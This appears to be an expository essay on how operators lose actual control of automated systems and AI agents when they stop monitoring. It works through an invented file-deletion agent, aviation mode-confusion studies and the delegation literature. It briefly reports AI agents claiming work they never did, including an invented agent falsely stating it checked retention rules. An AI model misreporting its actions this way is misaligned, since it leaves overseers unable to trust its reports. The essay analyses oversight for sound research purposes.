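# Loss of control when operators stop monitoring automated agents: what they feel, what they know and what they miss

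## Delegation, monitoring and two meanings of control

People have long handed work to automatic machinery. Autopilots hold an airliner's altitude, controllers regulate temperatures and flows in chemical plants, and more recently AI agents, programs built on a language model, have taken on computer work that involves many steps. In each case a person, the operator, sets the task and is responsible for the result, while a system, the agent, carries out the task through its own sequence of actions. Operators differ in how closely they follow along, and some do not look until the work is finished or somebody complains. Researchers in aviation, driving and computing have studied how this affects the operator's control. They use that word for both a real ability to steer what happens and a feeling of being in charge, and an operator can have one without the other.

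In an invented case, a company's shared storage is nearly full. The operator in charge of it tells an AI agent to delete files that nobody has opened for three years, then turns to next year's budget. The agent has permission to list, read and delete files in every department's folders, and the job takes about two hours. Some of the old files are tax records that nobody opens but the company must keep for seven years. The operator's instruction does not mention them.

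Such omissions are common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that people delegate in short, loosely specified instructions, which give the agent considerable discretion over how it does the work and reports back. If an operator never considers whether a nightly backup "opens" every file it reads, or whether "delete" means erase or move to a recycle folder, those decisions are left to the agent.

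### What the operator hands over and what she keeps

Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis's *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997) takes from management research a definition of delegation in which the person who delegates passes on authority but remains accountable. An operator who allows an agent to delete files, for example, still has to answer to the finance director if the tax records disappear.

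A more recent definition seems to conflict with the older one. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) count responsibility and accountability among the things that delegation transfers. But their proposal is for large networks in which people and agents take on work under contracts with automatic penalties for a breach, so the party that accepts a task can owe something if it goes wrong. The file task has no such contract, and even if a software supplier paid a penalty, the finance director would still expect the operator to answer for the result. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* recounts a different worry from writers on automated driving, that a gap in responsibility opens when a driver gives up part of the control to the vehicle. The older definition fits the cases here better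 because the operator remains answerable, but it leaves open whether she can still do anything about what she answers for.

Milewski and Lewis distinguish three kinds of performance control by when the operator exercises them: before, during or after the activity.

Before the agent starts, the operator can put the tax folder off limits, withhold permission to delete files in it, or ask to see a list of files before any are deleted. A withheld permission still applies if she stops monitoring, but it protects only the files she thought to cover, and in this case she did not think of the tax records.

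During the two hours, she can follow the agent's log, stop the agent, or answer its approval prompts, which are requests for permission to take a particular action. This kind of control uses up her limited attention.

Afterwards she can go through the list of deleted files, but this gives her control only if she can still restore any that should have stayed. Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task, one that calls for stricter limits than drafting an email. If the agent moved the files to a recycle folder that keeps them for 30 days, the operator has that long to find the mistake. If it erased them, she can't recover the tax records, though her review might improve the next instruction.

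Monitoring means following what an agent is doing, during or after the task, closely enough to notice a fault. It can be continuous, periodic or prompted by an event. Tomašev and colleagues separate checks on the outcome from checks on the process. The file task might pass an outcome check because it freed 400 gigabytes with no error messages, even though some of that space came from deleting the tax records. A process check could catch the fault by showing the name and folder of each file as it is deleted. It also takes more resources, and the DeepMind proposal reserves it for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the result.

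The operator can ask the agent for its status, or she can look at the storage and infer what the agent has done. The proposal describes this indirect method as less intrusive and possibly less precise. It has a clear advantage for deleted files because a directory listing does not depend on the agent's account of its own work.

### The control loop and the operator's place in it

The underlying idea comes from control engineering, where a controller repeatedly observes the state of a system, compares it with a goal and makes a correction. *Let Me Take Over* describes a continuous cycle of measuring and adjusting towards a desired state. A thermostat does this with one number, the temperature. The operator of the file agent does it when she reads a line in the log, compares it with what the company can accept losing, and either lets the agent continue or stops it.

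Actual control is the operator's ability to notice a wrong course, understand it and change it before harm is done. This is demanding because any one of these steps can fail while the others work. The log may refresh only once an hour, the operator may see the tax records go by without knowing the seven-year rule, or the stop button may take effect only after the agent has finished its current batch.

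That last condition makes control depend on speed. Suppose the agent deletes 100 files a minute and the operator checks the log every 30 minutes. She needs five minutes to work out what a suspicious entry means and one minute to halt the agent. In the worst case, the fault begins just after she checks, and the agent deletes 3,600 files in the 36 minutes before it stops. An agent that deleted one file a minute would delete 36. The operator is equally diligent in both cases, but she has much less actual control over the faster agent. If deleted files stay in a recycle folder for 30 days, she can restore them, and checking every half hour is more than enough.

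To judge a log entry, the operator needs some idea of what the agent is doing. The agent state is what the agent is actually doing, in which mode, and with which goal and permissions. Her mental model is her picture of how the agent behaves, what state it is in and what it will do next. If she believes that the agent moves files to the recycle folder when it actually erases them, even a complete and accurate log may not alarm her.

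Situation awareness, a related term from Mica Endsley's 1995 work, means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. In the file task, that would mean seeing "finance/2021" in the log, realising that the folder holds tax records, and expecting the 2022 folder to follow. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, argue that watching the road is not adequate monitoring unless the driver also understands how the situation will develop. By that standard, an operator could watch a scrolling log for two hours without adequately monitoring the task.

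The phrase "out of the loop" appeared, undefined, in a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control. Later writers on driving used it to mean either that the driver's hands were off the wheel or that the driver's mind was elsewhere. Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan, disagreed about what the loop was before settling on three definitions. A driver in the loop physically controls the car and monitors the situation. A driver on the loop has given up physical control but still monitors. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. The group treats these states as regions of a continuum and does not expect sharp borders between them.

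The scheme needs some adjustment for AI agents. Nobody steers a file-deletion agent by hand, so once the job starts the operator can at best be on the loop. For agents in general, out of the loop means no longer following the task closely enough to step in effectively. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the usual consequence in aircraft, power plants and cars: when the automation does something unexpected, the person in charge may struggle to understand it or to take over by hand. The paper attributes this to fading vigilance and complacency. Complacency here means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so someone who seldom checks a very reliable agent on a trivial job is not complacent.

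There is also more than one loop an operator can leave. In Merat and colleagues' account of driving, steering and braking form an inner loop that runs over fractions of a second to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes take seconds to minutes, and choosing a route takes minutes to hours. The file task has layers too. The agent decides about single files and works through folders, while the operator decides which records the company keeps. She could leave the file-by-file loop entirely and still govern the policy, as long as she gets enough information to tell when the policy needs changing. Much of the disagreement about unwatched agents is about whether this kind of control is enough.

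A breakdown is any point at which the agent stops doing what the operator wants, whether or not it halts or reports an error. In the file task, the breakdown happens at the first tax record, but the agent carries on at its usual pace and nothing on the screen changes.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Norman (1997), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, divided the acceptance of agents into a technical problem, guaranteeing that everything really is under control, and a social one, reassuring the user that it is. He thought both were hard and admitted that nobody yet knew how to solve the second. He preferred to reassure users with an accurate picture of the agent's actions, so that they could find out what it had done on their behalf, trace the sequence of its acts and undo any they did not want.

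Features like these, if they work, give the operator real control as well as comfort. A green tick and the words "cleanup complete" may reassure her just as well, but they don't let her trace or undo anything. So we need a separate term, perceived control, for how far the operator feels or believes that she could notice, understand and correct a wrong course. Crossing perceived control with actual control gives four cases.

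| | The operator has actual control | The operator lacks actual control |
|---|---|---|
| **She feels in control** | *Justified confidence.* The agent moves files to a recycle folder that keeps them for 30 days. The operator has practised restoring files, and she reads the full deletion list that evening. | *False confidence.* The agent erases files at once. Its closing message states that it checked each one against the company's retention rules. It made no such check, and the operator goes back to her budget. |
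| **She does not feel in control** | *Needless anxiety.* The recycle folder, the evening list and the operator's skill at restoring files are all in place, but she distrusts the arrangement and breaks off every ten minutes to read the log. | *Recognised loss.* The operator sees tax records disappearing and presses stop. The agent erases the rest of its queue before it halts. |

An operator's feeling of control and her actual ability to control the outcome depend on different things. A friendlier status message can raise her confidence without letting her do anything new. A recycle folder she has never heard of makes deleted files recoverable but does not calm her. Milewski and Lewis had already considered the anxiety of people who delegate and how status reports affect it, and laboratory experiments have since separated the feeling of control from the ability.

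Users of AI agents describe both cases of lost control in their writing. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user had not expected. Those posts contained 6,623 separate failures, and in about 10% of them the agent had reported actions it never took. One user was in the false-confidence cell until discovering that the agent, which had reported the work as done, had not updated one of 15 files.

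Another 15% were agents that kept running without making progress. One user counted 64 apologies and 294 attempts by the agent to stop itself. A loop like that is easy to notice, so these cases tend to be recognised loss, but a user who kills the process within a minute has lost control of little besides the money spent in that minute.

These percentages measure what people post about, and they probably understate false confidence because people cannot post about faults they have not found. The same researchers gave 73 experienced users written scenarios of such failures. The users rated the failures they considered more severe as harder to notice. These ratings are opinions and do not measure how often people notice failures, but if they are right, the worst failures are the most likely to leave an operator feeling that nothing is wrong.

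### What it can mean to eliminate monitoring

An agent can run "without monitoring" because the operator stops checking it, because the system stops showing what the agent is doing, or because another machine takes over the monitoring. The phrase covers all three cases, but they affect actual control differently.

An operator who stops checking the log can return to it whenever she likes, but how much control she keeps depends on whether something prompts her to return in time, such as a habit, an alarm or a call from the finance department. Norman expected people to want to know everything their agents did at first, and to find complete reports annoying once they trusted them. He thought they should be able to reduce the feedback but still have access to the full report. He compared it to a bank statement, which many people like to review even though they seldom find an error.

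An operator's diligence no longer helps when the system stops showing what it is doing. Tomašev and colleagues use the term black-box monitoring for cases where the person who delegates can see only the agent's inputs, its outputs and their direct consequences. They note that this is common with proprietary models and outside services. The operator of the file agent could still inspect the storage, but only after the deletions had happened. Partial displays create a milder version of the problem. A counter that reads "12,400 files processed" gives a live view of the agent but no information about tax records. Access to a language model's written reasoning would not fully solve the problem, because that reasoning does not always match what is going on inside the model.

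Monitoring can continue without the operator if another machine takes it over. A second program might check each file's location against a list of protected folders and block the deletion or raise an alarm. Merat and colleagues describe similar designs for cars, in which the driver does not supervise at all and only has to respond when the car asks them to take over. They add that in practice the driver may need to keep monitoring to be ready for the request.

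Tomašev and colleagues extend the idea to chains of agents. If A delegates to B, and B passes part of the work to C, B checks C and sends A a signed report, and A monitors how well B monitors C. The operator of the file agent would be in A's position. She would no longer need to read file names, but she would need to know whether the checking program has the right list of protected folders. If she wrote that list herself on the same afternoon as the instruction, she probably left the tax records out of both.

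## Does control require watching? The arguments

An operator who leaves the file names to a checking program, or who closes the log, has stopped monitoring the task. People have long disagreed about whether she has also given up control of it. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and flight decks, makes the classic argument that she has. The opposing argument comes largely from people who designed software agents in the 1990s. They pointed out that everyone depends on work they never watch, and that nobody has enough attention to follow everything.

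### The person left in charge

Bainbridge describes designers who consider human operators unreliable and try to replace them with automation. The operators keep the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Usually that means monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced. Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

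Taking over control requires practice. Bainbridge cites studies of plant operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators moved the output smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. The skill fades without use, so someone who once ran the plant well but has since only monitored it may handle it like a beginner. If the output starts to swing after she takes over, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or her last correction was clumsy. She also takes over when the process is already going wrong and the usual actions may not work.

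She will have lost track of the plant's current condition as well. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. She has to act on the little she can read off the panel, or spend time finding out more while the fault continues.

Some people were already worried in 1983 that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises the same worry about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts without writing any herself. She may eventually stop noticing what a draft has strategically left out. The lawyer is hypothetical, and the time it takes to lose such a skill surely varies, but the mechanism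 is the one Bainbridge described.

Bainbridge cites vigilance research from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The file agent's log differs slightly because names scroll past constantly, but nearly all are unremarkable, and the job lasts two hours. Making the operator write down readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. So the plant needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working.

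Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a tank leaks and a controller opens the inlet valve a little further each minute to compensate. The displayed level stays normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak is large. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to flag unusual changes in the settings they adjust as well as in the result.

Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it works properly. She called this an impossible task. If the computer decides faster than the operator can and weighs more factors, the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear by what standard if human judgement was too weak to make the decisions in the first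 place.

That seems too strong for many jobs given to AI agents, because checking work is often much easier than doing it. The operator could never sort 12,400 files by hand in two hours, but she can check in seconds whether the deletion list contains anything from the finance folder. The irony applies fully when checking is not much easier, as with a long legal argument or a design whose flaws show only in use.

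Bainbridge's argument suggests that watching may not be enough to keep control, although people usually read it as a case for keeping humans watching. She says that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone actively controlling the process could do. On that view, an operator loses control by looking away, but may also lose most of it by watching for years without ever controlling the process. She therefore recommends practice, either through a short period of hands-on control in each shift or on a simulator. She adds that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most investment in operator training.

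### Reassurance

Operators don't always accept being limited to monitoring. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She thought monitoring, which is boring but carries great responsibility, was among the worst jobs there are.

Milewski and Lewis, who considered status reports as a way to relieve the anxiety of delegating, also raised the idea of a status channel independent of the agent. Such a channel, like the directory listing in the file task, can't repeat the agent's misunderstanding of the job.

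Of Norman's two requirements, making sure that everything is technically under control should come before reassuring the user that it is. He thought people had reason for their doubts. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, he wrote that large automated systems had a poor record and that he would not board an airliner without pilots. He wanted agents to ask explicit permission before taking expensive or unwanted actions. He also warned that giving software a human face or voice would lead people to expect human understanding that it didn't have.

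His plan has a weak point. He thought the amount of information and control a person needs would depend largely on how comfortable that person felt, and he expected comfort to grow as agents became more reliable. But an operator's comfort grows with the number of jobs in which she has noticed nothing wrong, including jobs with faults that nobody discovered. Suppose the file agent destroys something important in one job out of every 200. The chance that 20 jobs in a row go well is about 90%, so most operators would finish 20 jobs with a perfect record and believe they had good reason to reduce the reports.

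Reassurance without technical control therefore produces false confidence. A current example is OpenAI's promise to users when ChatGPT acts for them: "Most importantly, you're always in control." OpenAI explains that ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions and that the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop a task at any point. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, objects that this makes the user responsible for preventing harm, even though overseeing an agent is neither easy nor natural.

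The features OpenAI lists are useful, though a stop button helps only an operator who already knows that something is wrong. A permission request could alert her if the software classes the action as consequential, but in the file task, deleting a tax record looks exactly like the thousands of deletions she asked for.

European data protection law restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators do not accept a token human review as a way around this rule. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that a human in the loop can become an "empty procedural shell".

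### The case for looking away

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland debated delegation at two conferences in 1997. The published excerpts, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), show that they agreed on more than the title suggests. Shneiderman favored direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see each result within a tenth of a second. He thought users who could see and predict what a system did would take responsibility for it.

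Shneiderman's best evidence was a plot of 4,700 young offenders' ages against the number of days officials took to decide on their treatment plans. His group saw odd lines in the plot and suspected a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found young people from one county who had arrived on the same day on the same drug charge and had received their plans together. Nobody had asked the software to look for drug raids, and Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything the eye picks up in a moment. With the tax records, too, an operator who looks at the list might catch a problem she never thought to specify.

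Maes started from the shortage of attention. People had more and more to keep track of, and past some point an overloaded person has to delegate. She compared an agent to a car mechanic. She doesn't know exactly how he will fix the engine and doesn't mind, as long as he does the job more or less satisfactorily and saves her time. Even a perfect interface for repairing engines would not make her want to repair one. (Overload doesn't always push people this way. Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1972 that people let a computer carry most of the work when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.)

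Maes also answered the worry about lost skills, which she attributed mainly to Jaron Lanier, another critic of agents. She accepted that she would never learn about cars, and said this was no problem as long as she could always call another mechanic. That is a good reply where a substitute exists, but it fails in Bainbridge's control room, because the operator is the substitute when the automation fails.

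Kasbah, a marketplace from Maes's laboratory where agents bought and sold second-hand goods, shows how an owner can keep control without watching. A student could tell an agent to sell a U2 album for $12, to go no lower than $9, and to hold out on price until close to the end of two months. The student could then forget about it. If the marketplace enforces the floor, the worst price the agent can accept is $9, which the student agreed to in advance. The floor doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as selling the wrong album, so the student keeps control only over what the limits cover.

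Maes chose tasks like this deliberately. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, she replied that she had been working on applications where errors do little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. She was less precise about control. She wanted an interface in which the user "feels in control or has control when he or she wants it", which treats the feeling and the fact of control as alternatives and so blurs most of the difference between Norman's two requirements.

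Shneiderman also conceded "half a point" about software that adapts out of sight. A computer constantly rearranges files on its disk and a car engine adjusts itself to the temperature, but nobody needs to watch either, because the saved file opens and the car goes. So he thought control required predictable behaviour at the level the user cares about, rather than watching everything. He thought it also required thorough training for emergencies, because he believed that people in an emergency can't solve problems and can only do what they have rehearsed.

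Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, used the camera to photograph the debate. He pointed it at the stage without knowing that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and it focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman discovered this when he went through the slides and found almost all of them unusable. The loss was trivial, but nobody noticed the fault in time to retake the pictures.

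### Trust, limits and who does the checking

Maes delegated tasks she would rather not do, but Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi argue in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) that agents are most useful for tasks people cannot do because they lack up-to-date local knowledge, expertise or speed. People then have to use what Falcone and Castelfranchi call open delegation, specifying a result and leaving the method to the agent. Asking them to follow every step makes little sense, since they delegated the steps because they didn't know them.

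This is the strongest theoretical reason for looking away, but the two researchers still do not give up control entirely. They define control as checking whether an action has succeeded, and they treat the check as a task that a person can assign separately. In the file task, the operator could review the deletions herself, ask the agent to check its own work, give the check to someone else, or skip it. An agent that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault.

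Falcone and Castelfranchi also see a drawback in a more capable agent. An agent that only follows orders deletes the tax records, while a more capable one might recognise them and archive them, which serves the operator better than what she asked for. But the more freely an agent solves problems, the more likely it is to surprise her, and she would have to work out whether each surprise was good judgement or a fault.

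Trust can replace some checking. If an agent has handled many similar jobs well, and someone has examined the results carefully, the operator can reasonably look less often. In *Trust and control*, Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that control can raise trust as well as lower it, so the two are not simply opposites. They distinguish control that prevents mistakes from control that prevents damage after a mistake. This distinction shows why trust is only a partial substitute for control. A well-founded belief that mistakes are rare may justify taking a risk, but it doesn't repair the damage if a mistake happens, such as the loss of a deleted file.

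Enforceable policies are a firmer way to prevent mistakes. A policy in this sense is a rule that software outside the agent applies to each of its actions, whatever the agent has planned. "Please avoid the finance folder" is an instruction, and an agent can misread it. A refusal built into the storage system works however the agent reads its instructions. (Other systems judge each action case by case, which is closer to having a second reviewer.)

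A policy can guard against a danger without naming it, unlike a ban on the finance folder. The storage system could keep everything the agent deletes for 30 days, or limit the agent to 500 deletions a day from any one department. The first rule would protect tax records that the operator had forgotten about, and the second would partly protect them. However, the limit would slow the job, and the deleted files would have to be kept on a different disk, because keeping them on a full one frees no space.

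### How long the operator has

Whether an operator can do without watching depends on time. She can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time to irreversible harm

Suppose the agent moves deleted files to a holding area and erases each one 20 minutes later. If it deletes the first tax record at 2:00, the record is erased at 2:20. The operator needs ten minutes to diagnose the problem, because she has to call the finance department about the seven-year rule, and two minutes to stop both the deleting and the erasing. That leaves her eight minutes to notice the problem.

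If she checks the log every 30 minutes and the fault begins at a random moment, her next check is equally likely to come at any point in the following 30 minutes. She prevents the harm only if she checks within eight minutes, which has a probability of 8/30, or 27%. If she checks every five minutes, the total is at most 5 + 10 + 2 = 17 minutes, so she always prevents the harm. If she never checks, she can prevent it only if the agent or another program raises an alarm within the eight minutes.

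Bainbridge's point about fading skill applies to the same calculation. An operator who has never cleaned up the storage by hand might need 16 minutes for the diagnosis because she has to learn what the folders are for, and she would then have two minutes to notice the problem.

| How often she checks | Harm prevented if diagnosis takes 10 minutes | Harm prevented if diagnosis takes 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
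| Constantly | 100% | 100% |
| Every 5 minutes | 100% | 40% |
| Every 10 minutes | 80% | 20% |
| Every 30 minutes | 27% | 7% |
| Never, with no alarm | 0% | 0% |

Checking every five minutes always protects a practised operator but protects an unpractised one less than half the time. If diagnosis took 18 minutes or more, even constant watching would fail.

These figures overstate the operator's chances of success because they assume that she spots the fault whenever she looks. If each look instead has an independent 50% chance of revealing the fault, and diagnosis takes ten minutes, checking every five minutes works in 65% of cases and checking every 30 minutes in 13%. The figures also leave out the time she needs to reorient herself, a delay that experimenters have measured in drivers and pilots.

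Maes's point about attention also applies here. Checking an agent every five minutes means about 24 checks in a two-hour job. If each check takes a minute, monitoring one agent takes 24 minutes of the operator's time. Monitoring four takes 96, which leaves her 24 minutes for the budget and may defeat the purpose of delegating.

An alarm that sounds promptly gives her the full eight minutes without any of this effort, but only for faults it can detect. Bainbridge's question about who notices a dead alarm still needs an answer, because an operator who hears nothing for a month can't tell whether the alarm is working. Bainbridge thought that rare events which people must notice quickly might need alarms on the alarms.

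### Which tasks each side is right about

Maes is right about tasks that leave a long time to undo mistakes, such as the file job with a 30-day recycle folder, and about tasks with enforced limits that keep the worst result within what the owner has already accepted, such as selling the album. An operator can have actual control over these tasks without watching the agent work, provided that the limits cover the harm she cares about and someone eventually checks what the agent did.

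Bainbridge is right about an aircraft in flight or a reactor, where nobody can restore an earlier version and a safe shutdown may be impossible or slow. An operator who doesn't know the current state of such a process has very little time and spends much of it catching up. Bainbridge considers it reasonable to leave the shutdown to the operator if the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

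For the fastest irreversible tasks, watching gives an operator no more control than looking away. This applies to some office work too. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay that applies Bainbridge's paper to AI agents, cautions that plant operators often have only seconds to act, so Bainbridge's advice needs adjusting for agents in white-collar jobs. That is fair for a draft report, which can wait until somebody reads it. But an agent that emails customers or transfers money can do irreversible harm in a second, before an operator who is watching can stop it. Operators have to control those actions beforehand, by limiting them, delaying them or not delegating them.

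Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and civil-society groups, uses similar criteria to decide when an agent most needs real-time failure detection. It considers the stakes, whether anyone can reverse the action, and what tools and access the agent has. It lists deleting records as an irreversible action, along with financial transfers. In the file task, reversibility depends on whether the agent is set to erase files or only move them. An operator who is wrong about that setting may choose a schedule of checks that gives her no control.

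## How an operator's mental model separates from the agent's actual state

An operator can understand how an agent deletes files without realizing that it is deleting them. Suppose the agent works through a company's folders one at a time and offers a trial run, which lists the files it would delete but doesn't delete them. The operator tries this on the marketing folder, then reads and approves the list, and the agent deletes the files. She then sends it to the finance folder, expecting another trial run and a chance to approve the list. But the software keeps her earlier approval for the whole session, so the agent lists the finance files and immediately deletes them.

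So far she is wrong about one setting, but that mistake leads to others because she relies on it to interpret everything that follows. She expects the agent to stop and wait for her, so she is in no hurry to look. When she does, the screen reads "1,800 files processed", which could describe either a trial run or a deletion. She takes it to mean that the agent has listed 1,800 files. She had expected about 3,000, and in a trial run the obvious explanation would be that the three-year cutoff is too strict. She changes it to two years to see what else turns up. This would be harmless in a trial run, but the agent is deleting files, and it erases another year of the company's finance files.

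Nothing on the screen was false, and the operator's reasoning after the first mistake was sensible. The stop button worked the whole time, but she had lost actual control because she had no reason to press it and the one change she made destroyed more files.

Checking more often would not have helped the operator much, because she would have read the counter the same way each time. She needed evidence that showed whether the agent was erasing files or only doing a trial run, such as free disk space, which rises when files are erased but not during a trial run.

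### A captain's correction at 4,000 feet

Something similar happened to an airline captain in a flight simulator during a NASA study in which 22 crews flew realistic two-hour missions. Rushby (2002) retells the case in detail in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

The crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed a function called altitude capture. While it stayed armed, the autopilot would level the aircraft off at 5,000 feet, however fast or steeply it climbed. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to a different climb mode. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to begin levelling off, so it entered a special mode for that manoeuvre and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a wheel to set a climb rate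 of about 4,000 feet a minute. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and because altitude capture was disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

As the aircraft went through its assigned altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the button that holds the current altitude, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where it might have met other traffic in a real flight.

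Altitude capture had armed, and the autopilot had started to level off as the captain wanted, but his own adjustment cancelled the manoeuvre. The panel gave one clue that altitude capture was no longer armed, a small window that changed from "ALT" to blank. The window would also have been blank if the function had never armed, so the display was consistent with the captain's mistaken belief that it hadn't.

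The pilot could not have noticed the change before he turned the wheel, because the two were only a tenth of a second apart. He had more time afterwards, but at 4,000 feet a minute an aircraft covers the last 1,000 feet in 15 seconds.

Turning the wheel was a mode error. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe this as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode of a device when the device is in another. They stress that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same action in different modes. The wheel's design therefore contributed to the error along with the captain, because the same turn would have been harmless a tenth of a second earlier but now cancelled the levelling-off.

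Researchers first studied mode errors with simple devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. Sarter and Woods argued that the idea had to be broadened to cover automation that changes mode by itself. An operator of such a system can go wrong by doing nothing, because she doesn't know there is anything to correct.

*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) uses the broader term "automation surprise" for situations in which automation behaves in a way that its supervisor did not expect. Rushby says the surprise occurs when the system departs from what the operator's mental model predicts. By that definition, the operator of the file agent has an automation surprise when the first finance file disappears, well before she feels surprised. Changing the cutoff is an additional mode error. Wrong beliefs about mode have contributed to fatal air crashes.

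### What pilots knew about their own automation

Sarter and Woods, at Ohio State University, spent several years studying how airline pilots understood the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, and published the results between 1992 and 1995. The system can follow a programmed route, altitude and speed for almost a whole flight and gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude. It changes mode when the pilot selects a new one, but also automatically when the aircraft reaches a target or when the pilot's settings would lead to an unsafe speed.

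Of 887 pilots at one airline who were sent a questionnaire, 135 replied. About two-thirds of those agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with surprising stories may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages are uncertain and were less useful than the stories themselves.

Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. In the most common type, the pilot chose a rate of climb or descent that pushed the airspeed out of its target range. The system then dropped the chosen rate and switched to a different mode, so the rate could change dramatically without further input from the crew.

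Another crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did so without changing the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft flew on level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer descended at an excessive 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert. The incorrect stored altitude had caused no trouble earlier in the cruise. A gap between the operator's model and the agent's state may have no visible effect until something happens that depends on it.

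Sarter also watched ten crews in 15 simulator sessions while they trained for the aircraft. They learned the standard procedures quickly, but even in the last sessions many had gaps in their understanding of how the parts of the system worked together. Some could describe what the automatic throttle did during a normal takeoff but had difficulty applying this to an aborted takeoff.

The third study was an experiment with 20 pilots. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours on highly automated aircraft, and the other six had almost finished their training. Each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers included events chosen from the earlier reports and, during quiet periods, asked the pilots what the system would do next.

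Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The group did much worse when they had to predict the system's behaviour or deal with something unusual.

| What the pilots had to do | How the 20 pilots did |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 16 did not mention disconnecting it. Below 64 knots it pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back. |
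| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither. |
| Say when the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude, and 8 knew only that it depended on altitude. |
| Leave the automatic approach mode after it has locked on to the runway's signals | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none. |

The researchers also switched off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at directly, yet some took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods did not time the delay precisely. They concluded that removing something from a display may be a poor way to signal a fault. The same concern applies to the captain's blank window.

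Experience helped prevent some mistakes. Five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to switch on a mode to reach it, making this mistake nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did this, once each. But five of the experienced pilots switched on the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't descend.

The experiment is a limited measure of lost control because much of it tested what pilots could explain, and nobody actually abandoned a takeoff. A pilot who felt the throttles move forward might have held them back, as two said they would. The participants were 20 volunteers on one type of aircraft, so the figures can't be carried over to other aircraft, let alone to AI agents. The experiment still shows that trained professionals can operate a system successfully for hundreds of hours with a mental model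 that is wrong in important places.

Sarter and Woods suggest that experience had not corrected these models because pilots stayed with a few methods they knew well and rarely met situations that would have exposed their mistakes. When such a situation did arise, the displays showed so little about the automation that a pilot might learn nothing from it. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. An operator who is unaware of such gaps is likely to feel a strong sense of control.

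### Comparing two diagrams

Rushby, a computer scientist, proposed a way to find such mismatches before they surprise anyone. An analyst draws two state diagrams, which show the states a system can be in and the events that move it between states. One diagram describes the machine, and the other describes what an operator might plausibly believe about it. A program then feeds the same events to both, in every possible order, and looks for a point where they disagree. This exhaustive search, called model checking, works because each diagram has a limited number of states.

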